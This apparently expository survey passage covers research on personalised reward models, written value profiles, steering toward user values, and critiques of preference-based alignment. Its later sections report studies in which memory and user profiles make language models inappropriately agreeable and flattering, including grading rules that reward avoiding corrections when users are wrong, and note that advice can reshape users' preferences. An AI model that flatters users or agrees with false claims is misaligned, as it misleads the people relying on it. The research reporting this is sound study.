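A neural network called an encoder estimates z from a few of the user's past comparisons. Training penalises estimates that are far from a distribution shared by all users, which works much like shrinkage in a hierarchical choice model.

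In one test, each simulated user cared about either helpfulness or honesty. The personalised reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted their choices 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the pooled model. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. However, the test excluded pairs of answers that all users ranked the same way, so a pooled model could hardly beat chance. Real users surely agree more often, so personalisation would have less to add.

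*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the method can fail. In some cases, z carried no information about the user and the reward model did not use it. The encoder did separate users clearly on *Pets*, a simple dataset in which users prefer different animals. The paper's remedy uses a fictitious user who makes the opposite choice in every pair. If the encoder gives the real and fictitious users the same z, it has learned nothing about either. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) guides the reward model with written personas instead.

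Predicting individual preferences remains hard even for much stronger models. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of the frontier models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. Size alone didn't help much, since a reward model with 7 billion parameters did better than a model from the same family with 20 billion.

### Profiles in plain words

A user can't interpret or correct a list of numbers like z. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses written profiles instead. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that might explain them, such as a "strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy". A second model, trained for this task, predicts the person's other ratings from the description.

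The researchers compared this with giving the second model demographic facts, the original ratings or no information. They measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if that probability is 50% with no information, 60% with the original ratings and 57% with a profile, the errors are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.56. The profile then keeps 0.13 of the 0.18 improvement from the original ratings, or about 72%.

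On the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. The predictions could still be inaccurate, as the example shows. Demographics usually added little, except in the survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a great deal. Using profiles and demographics together generally worked best.

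Sorensen and colleagues then grouped people into segments, as market researchers do. They took 100 of the written profiles, chose a few that together best fitted everyone's ratings, and assigned each person to the closest one. For political opinions and toxicity, eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for each person. For hate speech and moral judgements, grouping people lost much more information. The political groups largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, while the toxicity groups cut across every demographic category. A developer may therefore need only a few segments for some questions and individual profiles for others.

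As with purchases, several values could explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may choose between such explanations arbitrarily.

### From a questionnaire to an answer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) avoided this guesswork in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* by asking people about their values directly. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans completed the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers scored each person on 19 values relative to that person's own average, then chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible from one another.

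The study also used a language model to write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In a sample of real conversations, such conflicts appeared in 25% of requests for personal advice.

When a user makes a request, such as for advice on whether to accept a promotion in a city far from her ageing parents, a language model gives each value a relevance score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each score by the value's importance to the user and selects the two values with the highest products.

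| Value | Importance to her | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for family and friends | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Personal security | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stimulation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Protecting nature | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The system would instruct the assistant to base its advice on care and security and to give achievement less weight. It would leave out nature, her most important value, because the question is unrelated to it. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the system doesn't steer the answer.

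The simplest way to steer a model toward selected values is to name them in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also combined prompting with two methods that act inside the model. Activation steering adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other method trains a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of answers in which one expresses the value and the other doesn't.

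Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The researchers measured the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile, where 1 means that both put the values in the same order of priority. A different model rated each answer's logic from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Information or method | Match with the user's values | Logic |
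|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and extra training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Giving the assistant a user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics made almost no difference. Giving it only the relevant values worked better than giving it the full profile. The four methods that the researchers could test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model, ranked in the same order.

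The scores mainly show that the assistant followed its instructions. If the prompt asks for advice based on security, an answer that stresses security will score well, even if the advice is bad. Human readers noticed only a small change, rating the selected values at 4.44 out of 6 in ordinary answers and 4.62 when the prompt included those values. The 152 profiles were also unusually diverse. Ordinary answers would probably suit a random group of users better than they suited this one, so personalisation would add less.

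The model was hardest to steer towards self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that its training makes it cautious and concerned for others, so advice that puts status or wealth first goes against its defaults. Personalisation still gave users who prioritise these values better-matched answers, but the match remained worse than for other users.

The automatic judge may have the same bias. It gave lower logic scores to advice based on personal interests even when only the values named in the prompt changed. Human readers were more generous, giving the method with extra training 3.88 for logic, compared with the judge's 3.41.

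### Values over a longer conversation

All these results come from single answers, but people often discuss a difficult decision over many messages. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. Each of the ten scenarios set either self-direction against security or universalism against power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value and had the simulated user push towards the same value or its opposite.

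Without steering, all three models tested favoured self-direction over security, and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user pushed for opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the assistant or the user pushed for that value.

A personalised assistant should normally be steered towards its user's own values, so the conversations in which the standing instruction and the simulated user pushed towards the same value are more relevant. Even then, steering could wear off. In one set, both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power, and the model expressed power for the first few turns but had returned to universalism by the seventh. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same model for their main experiments, so their scores might well fall over a longer conversation.

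Activation steering lasted longer but sometimes made the text incoherent. Steering the model Qwen3-14B towards security cut its coherence score from about 84 out of 100 to between 21 and 25, and its answers became repetitive loops. A fluent answer that has drifted is probably more dangerous than a repetitive one, because the user may not notice the drift.

The evidence is limited because a language model played every user, and real people may push harder, change the subject or give up. The tool used to measure values from the model's internal activity was also only moderately accurate, and it hadn't been checked against human judgements of the conversations.

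### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Better steering would not settle what an assistant should serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that a preference only ranks options and doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Just as buyers may want a quiet kettle for different reasons, two users may choose the same gentle review for different reasons and want quite different feedback on a job application. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system needs to understand the values and reasons from which people construct their preferences in order to predict what they want in a new situation.

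Some values may also have no common scale. A person choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equal. A reward model would nonetheless give one option a higher score or give both the same score.

People's preferences change as they learn and reflect, but also as they adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that serves what people want now may change what they want later. Designers of recommendation software often assume that the content people are most likely to engage with is what they find most rewarding. An assistant that learned from how long users kept talking would rely on the same mistaken assumption, and a company that earned money from ads would have a reason to allow this.

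Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which everyone affected should help to set. A general assistant would try to meet the standard of a good assistant. The researchers think many raters already do something like this. When people judge how well an answer follows instructions, they assess whether it is good of its kind rather than what would be best for their own lives.

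Defenders of preferences have some good replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that reward models can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to weigh cost against quality. A system could also aim at informed preferences, what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because it doesn't settle what the system should do when a person's values really change.

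Another reply is that somebody has to decide what a good assistant does. People disagree about that too, and a developer who wants to find out will probably end up asking them to compare answers again. Following people's preferences also protects them from being told what is good for them. A writer who wants blunt reviews, for example, shouldn't have to justify it. The case against following preferences is therefore weakest for tone and strongest for advice that could change someone's life.

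A value profile addresses part of the objection because it records a possible reason for a choice. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiply importance by relevance, which puts all 19 values on one scale. A profile can also become outdated. Someone who put achievement first at 25 may have different priorities after having a child, and an assistant with the old profile would keep recommending promotions.

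Updating the profile from the user's choices doesn't fully solve this, because advice affects choices. Suppose a man has no preference between his career and his family, and follows the assistant's advice 70% of the time. If the assistant recommends the career option in 80% of cases, he will choose it 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Software that learned from those choices would rate him as favouring his career, although the advice created the difference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a system's success in satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people or shapes what they want.

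The philosopher Benjamin Lang has proposed personalised advisers designed around a person's aspirations and identity over time. Matthieu Queloz objected that powerful companies or governments could use them to manipulate people. Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that his design should rule out outside interference if developers honour it. This is a sensible aim, but users would need some way to check that developers had honoured the design.

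### Memory and flattery

Personalisation can also make an assistant sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user too much. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models either these conversations or a short memory profile based on them, and asked them for personal advice.

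With the memory profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't always make advice more agreeable. Models also explained politics in ways closer to the user's views, but only when they had inferred those views correctly. More accurate profiles could therefore make models mirror users' political views more.

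In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a failure only when the assistant should have corrected or questioned what the user said. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

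The same study looked for other causes of inappropriate agreement. Human ratings were a weak cause, since raters only slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, often when agreement was appropriate. A more worrying cause was the way developers describe values to automated judges. When the researchers asked a language model to write grading rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause such problems and trained a small model on rules that emphasised or suppressed each one. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points compared with suppressing them. The effect is modest, but it shows that grading rules based on reasonable values can encourage flattery.

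In a test from *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off made five models flatter users much less, but they still failed in about 30% of cases. The judge had access to the stored memories even when the models didn't, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as failure.

*OP-Bench* (2026) separates sycophancy about facts, memories and values. An assistant might accept a false claim, confirm a conversation that never happened, or endorse an exaggerated version of what the user believes. Sycophancy about values is especially hard to detect when answers are adapted to the user's values. If a man who values loyalty asks whether to lie to protect a friend, a careful answer and a flattering one may both mention loyalty, and both could score equally high on the measure that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use.

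### Correction, questions and limits

When a profile is written in plain words, the easiest remedy to offer is letting users correct it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could edit an inferred profile, and that reading it might help them decide which values they endorse. Editing would also let the new parent delete an old ambition. But people aren't always good judges of such profiles. In Yun and colleagues' study of a month of chats, some participants changed their view of themselves to fit the software's explanation. Correction doesn't prevent flattery either. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the matching profile was the one that increased inappropriate agreement, so a more accurate profile may make flattery worse.

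An assistant can also ask about the decision at hand instead of inferring values from the past. Poddar and colleagues developed a method for choosing the questions that reveal most about a user. A question helps only if users would answer it differently. In the short-story example, a new user has a 40% chance of preferring a gentle review, so guessing that she doesn't is right 60% of the time. If people report their taste correctly 90% of the time and she asks for a gentle review, the chance that she really prefers one rises to 86%. In simulated robot tasks, the method gave the same performance with half as many questions.

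Asking also helps when a user's values change, since the woman with the job offer can say what matters to her now. But too many questions are annoying, and people may not know the answer. An assistant could ask only when it is unsure about a value and the answer could change its advice. For example, it doesn't need to know how much someone cares about tradition to help with a spreadsheet.

Corrections and questions don't help when a user sincerely wants to hear something false, so assistants also need limits that no profile can override. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Such tasks are hard to recognise because many questions involve both facts and values. Someone who asks whether to refuse a vaccine may care deeply about personal freedom, and an assistant can discuss that value without changing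 what it says about the disease.

A reasonable rule would let the profile affect an answer's tone and the considerations it stresses, but not its facts, its warnings or the weight it gives to harm to others. This fits the idea of a good assistant better than simple preference matching. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that users should give informed consent, be able to withdraw it, and know when an answer has been tailored to their values, because such answers are likely to be more persuasive.

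Developers can test whether an assistant keeps its facts the same when it adapts to a user's values by asking it the same question with opposite value profiles. One answer about a vaccine might emphasize personal choice and the other might emphasize protecting neighbours, but both should give the same figures for side effects.
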